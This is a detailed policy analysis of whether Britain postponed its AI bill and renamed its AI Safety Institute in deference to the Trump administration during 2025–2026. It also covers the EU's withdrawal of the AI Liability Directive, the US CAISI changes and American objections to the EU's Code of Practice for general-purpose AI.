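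But vagueness is an odd reason to reject a non-binding text, since Britain could have signed and published its reservations. Canada, Japan and Australia, which all depend on American protection, signed. Ministers had an obvious motive for caution, since Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, including Britain's. The BBC reported that Britain would not immediately retaliate. Ministers' preferred themes, opportunity and security, were also close to Vance's, and three days after his speech they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of Britain's AI institute.

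A wish to avoid annoying Washington probably contributed to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration, but the public evidence cannot show whether it was decisive. The refusal also does not meet the definition of deference, because Britain did not drop a planned rule. At most, it shows that ministers were reluctant to be seen siding with Europe against the United States that week, when they still had to decide what to do about their own AI bill.

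### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on the day of Vance's speech. The proposals it listed for withdrawal included the AI Liability Directive, which it had put forward in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm involving AI.

Under ordinary fault-based rules, a claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. That is difficult when a system is opaque and the company holds the records. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty caused what its system did. For example, if recruitment software wrongly rejected an applicant who could show that the developer had not run tests the law required, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the rejection,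 and the developer would have had to prove otherwise.

The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. It said it would assess whether to put forward another text or try a different approach. Negotiations had made little progress in more than two years. The EU had also revised its separate product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, so some victims would be able to claim for defective AI products without proving fault.

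Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the directive through the European Parliament, disputed this. He accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West" approach to liability that would benefit only large technology companies. Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it was early to declare agreement impossible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, then gave the Financial Times a somewhat different explanation, saying the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. She denied that the Commission was yielding to Trump or to American companies.

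Her denial is more convincing than Downing Street's. Vance had not mentioned the directive, and the Commission adopted its work programme within hours of his speech, too soon to have prepared it in response. The directive would have exposed European companies to claims as well as American ones. Von der Leyen's Commission had already made simpler regulation a priority, and technology companies had lobbied against the proposal. Commissioners may still have been glad to remove a possible irritant before trade talks with Trump, but the other reasons are enough to explain the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not affect the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

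### The memorandum of 21 February

Ten days after the Paris summit, the White House issued *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), in which Trump declared that foreign governments were using taxes, fines and regulations to take money from American companies. He said his administration would respond by "imposing tariffs and taking such other responsive actions" as necessary. The policy applies to any burden on American companies that is discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property away from them.

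The word "disproportionate" widened the policy considerably, because a law that treats every company alike can still burden American companies disproportionately if they dominate the market. Officials choosing a response were also to consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, which covers almost any serious regulation.

The memorandum imposed no tariffs. Trump instead gave his officials several tasks, of which these mattered most to Britain and the EU:

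- The trade representative was to decide whether to reopen the Section 301 investigations of digital services taxes in Britain, France, Austria, Italy, Spain and Turkey.
- The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative were to identify other foreign practices that harm American companies and recommend countermeasures.
- The same three were to investigate whether EU or British policies push American companies to moderate content or undermine free speech.
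- The trade representative was to create a process for American businesses to report harmful foreign taxes and regulations.

Each of the earlier Section 301 cases against digital taxes had concerned one country's tax. Under the memorandum, Washington could make the same threat against regulation in general, including rules that no American official had yet singled out.

The process for reporting complaints also gave developers a new way to put pressure on British ministers. Previously, a developer unhappy with a British proposal could threaten to invest elsewhere. Now it could also ask the US trade representative to act, and ministers had to allow for the possibility that he would. After February 2025 it is therefore harder to tell whether ministers feared a company or the American government, even where that government never objected itself.

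The memorandum specifically targeted digital taxes, restrictions on data flows, charges on streaming services and network use, and rules on online content. An accompanying White House fact sheet singled out the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. The memorandum did not mention AI, but the AI Act easily fitted its general wording. The Act's fines for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, still 18 months away, would fall mainly on American developers, and a company might argue that the documents it must give regulators put its intellectual property at risk.

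Britain was exposed sooner, through its digital services tax. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited the White House on 27 February to seek an economic agreement and protection from tariffs. At the press conference he told Trump that their countries took a similar approach to AI, seizing its opportunities instead of over-regulating it. His government was still promising an AI bill at the time.

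## February 2025 to May 2026: how the British bill was postponed

Starmer's government never announced that it was giving up the AI bill. Ministers kept promising it while the expected date moved from 2025 to 2026, then left it out of the programme for the next session of Parliament. They gave few reasons in public, so the evidence about their motives comes mainly from unnamed sources, the official wording at each stage and the order of events.

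| Date | Who spoke | What they expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Legislation in the following year |
| 10 January 2025 | Government reply to MPs | A consultation "shortly" |
| 24 February 2025 | Three Labour sources | No bill before summer 2025 |
| 7 June 2025 | Press reports of Kyle's plans | A wider bill in the next session, which might open in May 2026 |
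| 13 May 2026 | The King's Speech | No AI bill |

### The report of 24 February 2025

Most claims that Britain delayed the bill to please Washington go back to one newspaper story. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) appeared 13 days after Vance's speech in Paris and three days after Trump threatened tariffs over foreign regulation. Three Labour sources briefed on the plans said the bill would not reach Parliament before the summer, although ministers had intended to publish it before Christmas. The newspaper attributed the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration and wrote that Trump's election had "led to a rethink".

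The sources' own remarks are less clear about the reason, and they conflict on whether a bill had ever been ready. A senior Labour figure denied that it had, and said the bill was "properly in the background". This person's published quotations are about slipping dates and do not mention Trump. Another source said that a version existed but was now up in the air because of Trump. Only this source, in the published text, connects the delay with Trump, and the fear described is of losing business. Nobody in the story describes an American official asking Britain to drop the bill.

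The anonymous sources are better evidence for the new date than for the motive. Three people agreed on the date, and they were right that no bill would appear by the summer. But people "briefed on" a plan have heard about it and may not have taken part in the decision, and a "Labour source" could be an adviser, an MP or a party official. A supporter of the bill might have blamed Trump to embarrass ministers, while a loyalist might have found him a better excuse than an unfinished draft. The story is good evidence that people close to the government believed Trump's return had changed its calculations, but it does not show that Starmer or Kyle delayed the bill for that reason.

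The government's public statements confirm the delay. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had told MPs earlier in February that "there is no bill at the moment", two months after Kyle had defended the bill's contents to a committee. In reply to the Guardian, a spokesperson said the government remained committed to legislation and would consult the public "in due course". Six weeks earlier, the government had promised to consult shortly. The spokesperson did not address the claim about Trump, though governments often ignore such claims whether or not they are true.

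A month later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the same suspicion on the record. Jackson quotes her as saying that the committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. Onwurah did not claim to have seen evidence that it was. The technology department now said its proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment" and again promised a consultation in due course.

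Later accounts stated the claim more firmly than the first report had. By June the Guardian stated as background, without naming or describing a source, that ministers had chosen to wait and align with Trump's administration. TechMarketView (2025), a British technology analyst firm, added that closer scrutiny of American companies might affect wider relations with the US government. Delaying the bill for that reason would meet the definition of deference, but the firm did not explain how it knew. The rest of its account of the delay closely follows the Guardian's, so it adds little independent support.

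### A wider bill, tied to copyright

The summer date lasted about three months. On 7 June 2025 The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* reported that Kyle now wanted one large bill covering both safety and copyright. He planned to introduce it in the next session of Parliament, after a King's Speech that several sources thought might take place in May 2026. Labour had planned to introduce a short bill within months of taking office, but on that timetable legislation would arrive almost two years after the election, if at all.

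The government had a practical reason for this change. It was in a dispute with the House of Lords over a proposal to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and ministers did not want to settle the matter in the data bill then before Parliament. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill could be the "vehicle" for a solution, and that the work would start in earnest once the data bill had passed. Kyle had already told the Commons in May that AI and copyright belonged in a comprehensive bill.

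The data bill became law on 19 June. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act gave the government nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI training. That made March 2026 the natural earliest date for copyright legislation, and any safety duties in the same bill would have to wait too. Kyle had promised companies that there would be no "Christmas tree bill", but he was now adding copyright, the most contested technology question in Parliament, to a proposal about a handful of model developers.

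Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw the new plan as an attempt to position Britain between the United States and the EU. He thought ministers wanted to avoid rules aggressive enough to harm innovation but were still looking for ways to protect consumers. The New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) was harsher the same month, describing Starmer and Kyle as apparently mirroring American strategy. The government still promised to legislate but postponed the decision, which is consistent with both descriptions.

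### A new technology secretary and a request to regulators

Starmer reshuffled his ministers in September 2025, making Kyle business secretary and Liz Kendall technology secretary. The government had by then published neither a bill nor a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. In his final week as technology secretary, Kyle had told business leaders at Mansion House in London that AI could cut red tape and speed up approvals. He offered £2.7 million for regulators, including the energy and aviation authorities, to try out AI systems.

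After the reshuffle, the bill was still nominally planned. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile of Kanishka Narayan, who took charge of AI policy under Kendall, referred to a forthcoming AI bill. But the department was turning to other concerns. In December Kendall said she was especially worried about teenagers using chatbots, and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that when more than 100 parliamentarians called for rules on the most powerful systems that month, her department answered that AI was already regulated.

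Ministers put that answer into practice on 28 January 2026, when Kendall and Kyle wrote to 19 regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines regulator. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) told each regulator to publish a plan by May and report on progress every year. The plans were to include approval procedures that suit products updated after approval, and guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. Ministers also suggested releasing anonymised data and running "sandboxes", supervised trials of new products, where useful. They wanted regulators to remove unnecessary barriers and report how their approach had produced innovation and growth.

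Kendall and Kyle presented safety as a condition for adoption, because people will not use AI they distrust. Their argument has little to do with what Labour had promised, though distrust is a reasonable concern for a hospital buying diagnostic software or a bank using AI to assess loans. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists no body whose job is to examine frontier models before release. It also omits Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act and would have to deal with many chatbots. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still examined frontier models before release only by agreement.

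Sunak's government had made a similar request to regulators in early 2024, with a deadline of 30 April, according to the UK government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach*. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, had told the New Statesman that the Conservatives always meant to rely on existing regulators only until they brought in new measures. Labour had campaigned on introducing those measures, but 18 months after the election it was asking regulators for another round of plans. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May by describing its work on automated decisions and biometric technology, such as facial recognition.

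Observers had largely stopped expecting a bill by then. On 3 February 2026, *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation* (Hersey 2026) described the government as not planning any dedicated AI legislation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that ministers had announced a consultation late in the previous autumn and had still not produced it. He also pointed out that the government was telling critics that existing arrangements were adequate, though it had itself indicated that frontier AI, copyright and chatbots would each need new primary legislation (Acts of Parliament).

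### The King's Speech of May 2026 and the lapsed testing plan

On 13 May 2026 the King opened the session in which Kyle had planned to introduce his comprehensive bill. The King's speech, published as the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), did not mention AI. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) counts 37 bills in the programme. One of them was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which ministers would add powers over AI in October.

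The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) did mention AI, mostly as a reason to loosen rules. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let ministers temporarily relax existing laws so that companies could test new products in real conditions. If a trial succeeded, the government could make the change permanent. The notes mention medical AI devices and trials of AI products across several industries as possible uses. The bill would also give regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive a stronger duty to promote growth. Officials said that this was "not about deregulation" and promised safeguards for consumers and workers.

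The same notes contain a warning that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. This is evidence that ministers worried in 2026 about losing AI businesses. The warning is a poor argument against the original bill, which would have applied only to a few of the largest developers.

A week after the speech, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the Commons whether Britain should review its voluntary approach to testing. She said AISI's checks had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted compulsory vetting before release. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to the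 exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Those conversations may have gone further than the minister disclosed. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers had worked on compulsory testing before release during Starmer's last months in office. The work most likely lapsed because Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. Starmer was already in serious political trouble on the day of the King's Speech (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

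In his first week, Burnham also abolished the department responsible, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved several AI policy functions to a new department serving the prime minister and cabinet, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). He kept Narayan, the government's most knowledgeable minister on the subject, and allowed him to attend cabinet. Still, a reorganisation on that scale could easily halt an unpublished plan without anyone deciding against it.

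This plan counts against the idea that fear of Washington had ruled out compulsory testing. Trump was still president, and ministers were working on the duty that Labour had first proposed. But they had not yet made a public proposal, so nobody knows whether they would have gone ahead if the White House had objected.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Ministers feared losing investment throughout the period. They were courting AI companies before Trump won, and they still worried about companies leaving Britain in May 2026. Because the same fear was present when Labour promised the bill and when Kyle defended it in December 2024, it does not explain why the bill moved into the background over the following weeks. Trump's return helps to explain the timing, because Biden's reporting duties had disappeared and companies that faced no compulsory safety reporting at home would notice a British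 law more. Ministers could have delayed for that reason without expecting any reaction from the American government. If so, American policy caused part of the delay, but Britain was not deferring to the United States.

Ministers may also have feared retaliation. They were hoping for tariff relief in February 2025, and Vance had just warned governments against tightening controls on American technology companies. But Trump's tariff memorandum came only three days before the Guardian's report, too late to have caused a postponement that several people had already heard about, and the consultation had begun to slip even before the inauguration. American threats therefore better explain why ministers did not revive the bill than why they first postponed it.

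The copyright dispute accounts for much of the delay between June 2025 and the spring of 2026. It cannot explain the first postponement, because ministers were treating copyright as a separate matter in February 2025. It also did not force them to wait afterwards, since they could have passed the short safety bill on its own. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article from inside the party, blamed "competing priorities" for the slow progress. That is plausible for any government with a full timetable, but this government found room for 37 bills in 2026.

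Ministerial turnover explains less of the delay than it first appears to. Both postponements happened under Kyle, who remained in the cabinet and signed the letter to regulators with Kendall. The reshuffle may have delayed the bill by a few months in the autumn of 2025. Burnham's arrival probably did more damage to the 2026 testing plan.

Relying on existing regulators looks more like a way to manage without a bill than the reason for not having one. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and no minister later withdrew the argument that a voluntary code was an inadequate safeguard. This makes it hard to accept that ministers had come to believe existing regulators were enough, a change of mind on the merits that would explain the delay without deference to the United States.

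The best on-the-record evidence that ministers had the American government in mind dates from after Starmer left office. In September 2026 Darren Jones, who had been his chief secretary, wrote that Britain had special access to American models through AISI, and that this was part of the reason ministers would want to stay "in lock step" with Washington. Nation.Cymru quoted his remarks in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Jones was describing the incentives of Burnham's government and did not say that these incentives had delayed the bill. He also thought Britain could support mandatory testing and negotiate with Washington over how to apply it. But the access he described also existed under Starmer, and it depended on agreements that companies could end. A minister considering a law to make testing compulsory had to ask whether AISI would lose that cooperation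 before the law took effect.

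## 2025 and 2026: the British and American safety institutes are renamed

Labour had promised to put AISI, Britain's AI Safety Institute, on a statutory basis. There was still no sign of a bill on 14 February 2025, when the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The change came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so it looked like another concession to Washington. Less than four months later, the US Department of Commerce also removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

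The institutes' names changed in similar ways, but their work diverged. Britain's AISI kept studying dangerous capabilities and dropped one subject, bias. The American institute gained a duty to resist foreign regulation, and in 2026 the White House stopped it from publishing its findings.

### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would concentrate on: help with making chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop people making abuse images with AI. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research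 organisation.

The government promised that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On 24 February Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, that other programmes dealt with these subjects. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that a system is safe to use.

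Critics objected to both the omission and the new partners. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models have security flaws and could endanger the national security they are supposed to serve.

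Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These assurances are hard to reconcile with the decision on bias, but they are more credible for research on dangerous capabilities. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle still included the possibility that AI could escape human control among the institute's subjects. He also reported the institute's findings that AI models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

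Other parts of the speech would have pleased American companies. Kyle said they had led the way in taking security risks seriously, and told the institute to test models from any country. He promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That was true of the voluntary tests AISI already ran, but the promise was awkward because he was still planning a bill that was expected to make such tests compulsory.

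On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and promised to keep working with the institute on testing. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading developers. This gave them a commercial reason, regardless of Washington's views, to use language that would reassure companies whose models their own institute tested.

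### What the United States changed

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was far more hostile to regulation than Kyle had been. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI remained part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

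| Subject | AISI, from February 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Main focus | Main focus, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Not listed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Tests models from any country | Assesses adversaries' systems, including for hidden backdoors |
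| Standards | Not mentioned | Helps industry write voluntary standards and seeks American dominance of international ones |
| Foreign regulation | No role | Guards against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |

The last item had no British equivalent. Lutnick had given the body that worked most closely with AISI a task in the spirit of Trump's memorandum of 21 February. A British law requiring American developers to submit models for testing could easily have counted as burdensome. Still, the power to propose tariffs lay with the US trade representative, and the main news reports about CAISI in 2026 concerned its tests, funding and leadership, not disputes with foreign regulators. The new duty is good evidence of the administration's attitude but only weak evidence that it put pressure on Britain.

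Americans disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a new name for the same core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards innovation, speed and international competition.

For almost a year MacKenzie's reading fitted the facts better. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups, including one on the bias and limitations of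 generative tools. The US government had complained about ideological bias in AI but kept some technical work on bias, a subject Britain excluded from AISI's work.

### The White House takes control of CAISI

White House interventions in 2026 changed CAISI far more than its renaming had. In April officials forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

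In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to people cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while the administration carried out an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI and security. CAISI continued its tests internally. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported halt. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in for him.

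CAISI was renamed again in the autumn. After a lunch with technology executives on 29 September, Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time the name changed because of a government-wide rule on vocabulary, and it did not indicate anything about the centre's duties.

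The more important news that day was a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing. Some critics feared the White House would alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped closeness to Trump would bring it more money and prominence.

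### Budgets and published work

The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. DSIT (2025), the technology department's research spending plan, allocated AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is consistent with the Associated Press's comparison.

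However, this comparison leaves out $10 million that the American centre had borrowed from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. Transformer included the loan, bringing the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million, which made AISI's budget between five and six times as large. AISI also had more than three times the staff. Congress was considering a bill to increase the centre's funding to $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill, thought the work would eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

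The £60 million a year was a small cut from 2025/26, and DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over what period. Spread over four years, the money would raise the annual budget by half.

Under its new name, AISI launched a £5 million fund for outside research, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as misuse and the failure of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were helping non-experts do laboratory work previously beyond them, a finding quoted in the encyclopaedia article *AI Security Institute*. Kyle had cited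 the same line of research in Munich.

Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in 2026 credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may still have found some, because it was testing under tighter restrictions on what it could disclose. AISI's results depended on the access that companies chose to give it.

The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and testing, and Kyle said in Munich that Britain would give allies results it could not discuss in public. The arrangement survived both renamings, at least on paper. But by then the American institute was also responsible for resisting foreign regulation, and after June 2026 it could not publish its own assessments. British ministers were therefore working closely with a body whose instructions would have led it to oppose the law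 they had promised.

### Was the British renaming deference?

The evidence for American influence is strongest in the choice of words. Soon after Trump's order against ideological bias in AI and Vance's complaint about the policing of opinion, Kyle promised that AISI's scientists would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. British critics had not accused the institute of censorship, so his promise was probably meant to reassure Americans. In Munich the same day, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech.

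Britain could not have copied the American change of name, though, because the United States did not rename its institute until June. Vance's speech probably did not cause the reorganisation either, since a new team with the Home Office, a defence partnership and an agreement with Anthropic are unlikely to have been arranged in the three days after it. Ministers could have planned the reorganisation after Trump's election with his views in mind, but they have not published anything showing when they made the decision.

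They also had security reasons unrelated to Trump. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle justified the change by saying that the capabilities most relevant to national security had increased over the previous 18 months. That period began in 2023, under Sunak and Biden. Hogarth's claim that the institute had always concentrated on security is consistent with the Sunak government's original case for testing models. Voters may also find "security" easier to understand than "safety", as Kyle suggested when he said the name matched what most people would expect the institute to do.

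British ministers kept AISI's research on loss of control, although Lutnick's list for CAISI omitted the subject and it was the closest to the safety fears Vance had mocked. This suggests that satisfying Washington was not their main aim. Late in 2026, the prime minister was citing AISI's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Bias was the only subject ministers dropped, and that decision matched American complaints closely enough to suspect that Washington's views played a part.

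Even so, the renaming does not meet the definition of deference used for the AI bill. AISI had no power to make rules, so changing its name and subjects did not weaken any planned rule. No American official is known to have asked for the change. The more serious loss for the bill was that the government had not made AISI independent of ministers. Ten weeks after telling MPs that it should be, Kyle changed its name and removed a subject from its work by announcement. AISI was still a directorate of his department that June, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

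## March to August 2025: American objections and the EU's Code of Practice

The most specific known US objection to a frontier AI rule was to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU told the European Commission that it should not adopt the Code in its current form. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks after the original deadline. The final text was weaker than the March draft on several points and stronger on a few. Companies had asked for most of the changes that weakened it. The AI Act's duties for GPAI models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

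### How the Code works

The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code supplies that detail. Companies that follow it can cite it when the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI models, asks how they comply.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act.

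Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the AI Office, wrote the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and rights holders could comment. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

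The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every GPAI developer, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety process in these steps:

1. The company writes a framework that defines levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which risks it will accept.
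2. Before release, it identifies the model's risks, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It compares the results with its own limits, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
4. It sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the time the model reaches the market.
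5. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

Under the Code, companies set their own limits but have to defend them to a regulator. This goes further than the 2024 Seoul pledges, which gave no public authority the right to check compliance.

### The American letter

On 25 April, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US mission had written to the Commission and several European governments. The next day, Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli described the letter in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, for Bloomberg. An unnamed person familiar with the letter told them that it called the Code excessively burdensome and criticised the AI Act more broadly, and that Washington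 had offered to make its technology experts available to EU officials. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived.

*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), The Star's version of the Bloomberg story, includes a much larger demand. The same person said the Americans wanted the EU to pause the phased introduction of the whole AI Act until it had dealt with their complaints. No second source in the published reports confirmed this.

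The letter is much better evidence of pressure than Vance's speech in Paris, because it named the rule and asked for a particular result. But it is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which provisions the Americans opposed or compare them with the changes the drafters made. The reports also differ on what Washington wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* described a demand to withdraw the Code, whereas the MLex and Bloomberg reports described opposition to "its current form", a position that would have allowed a revised version.

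The Commission said it would not give way. It then missed the 2 May deadline for publishing the Code. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* cited several sources who now expected the Code before August. It also mentioned the American letter and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies.

The letter could have added to the delay, but the work was already behind schedule. The third draft had been due in mid-February and came out almost a month late, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The drafters accepted comments until 30 March and warned that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. That left them less than five weeks to finish.

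The Commission also played down any change in the companies' behaviour. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that American companies were "very proactive" in drafting the code and that he had not seen them pull back because of the new administration.

### What companies asked for

Companies were lobbying against the Code before the American government intervened. In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. He also said that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure officials understood its experience. The same month, a Google executive told Politico that the provisions on copyright and outside testing went too far. Kaplan's remark suggests that companies may have supplied Washington's objections. If they did, a concession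 that pleased both could have resulted from pressure by either.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a response filed in the German parliament's lobby register, gives a detailed list of industry requests. The main one was that outside evaluation should be voluntary. The response argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that few qualified evaluators exist, and that there are no agreed standards for judging them. These are real difficulties. The case for outside evaluation is that a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether it is safe.

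Other participants thought the drafters had already conceded too much:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft was considerably weaker than the first and covered a narrower range of risks, although it made it harder for companies to avoid outside evaluation.
- Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a response from Swedish rights holders, objected that developers could still collect material from pirate sites that no court or public authority had identified as such.
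- Current and former European lawmakers warned that making some risk tests voluntary could let developers with extreme political positions distort elections, according to Fortune (2025).

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune in March that the political climate may have contributed to the weakening of the Code. This was a month before the American letter became public, so any influence at that stage would have come from anticipating American objections. His suspicion is reasonable, and he knew the negotiations well, but companies were also pressing for a lighter text, which could explain the changes without any influence from Washington.

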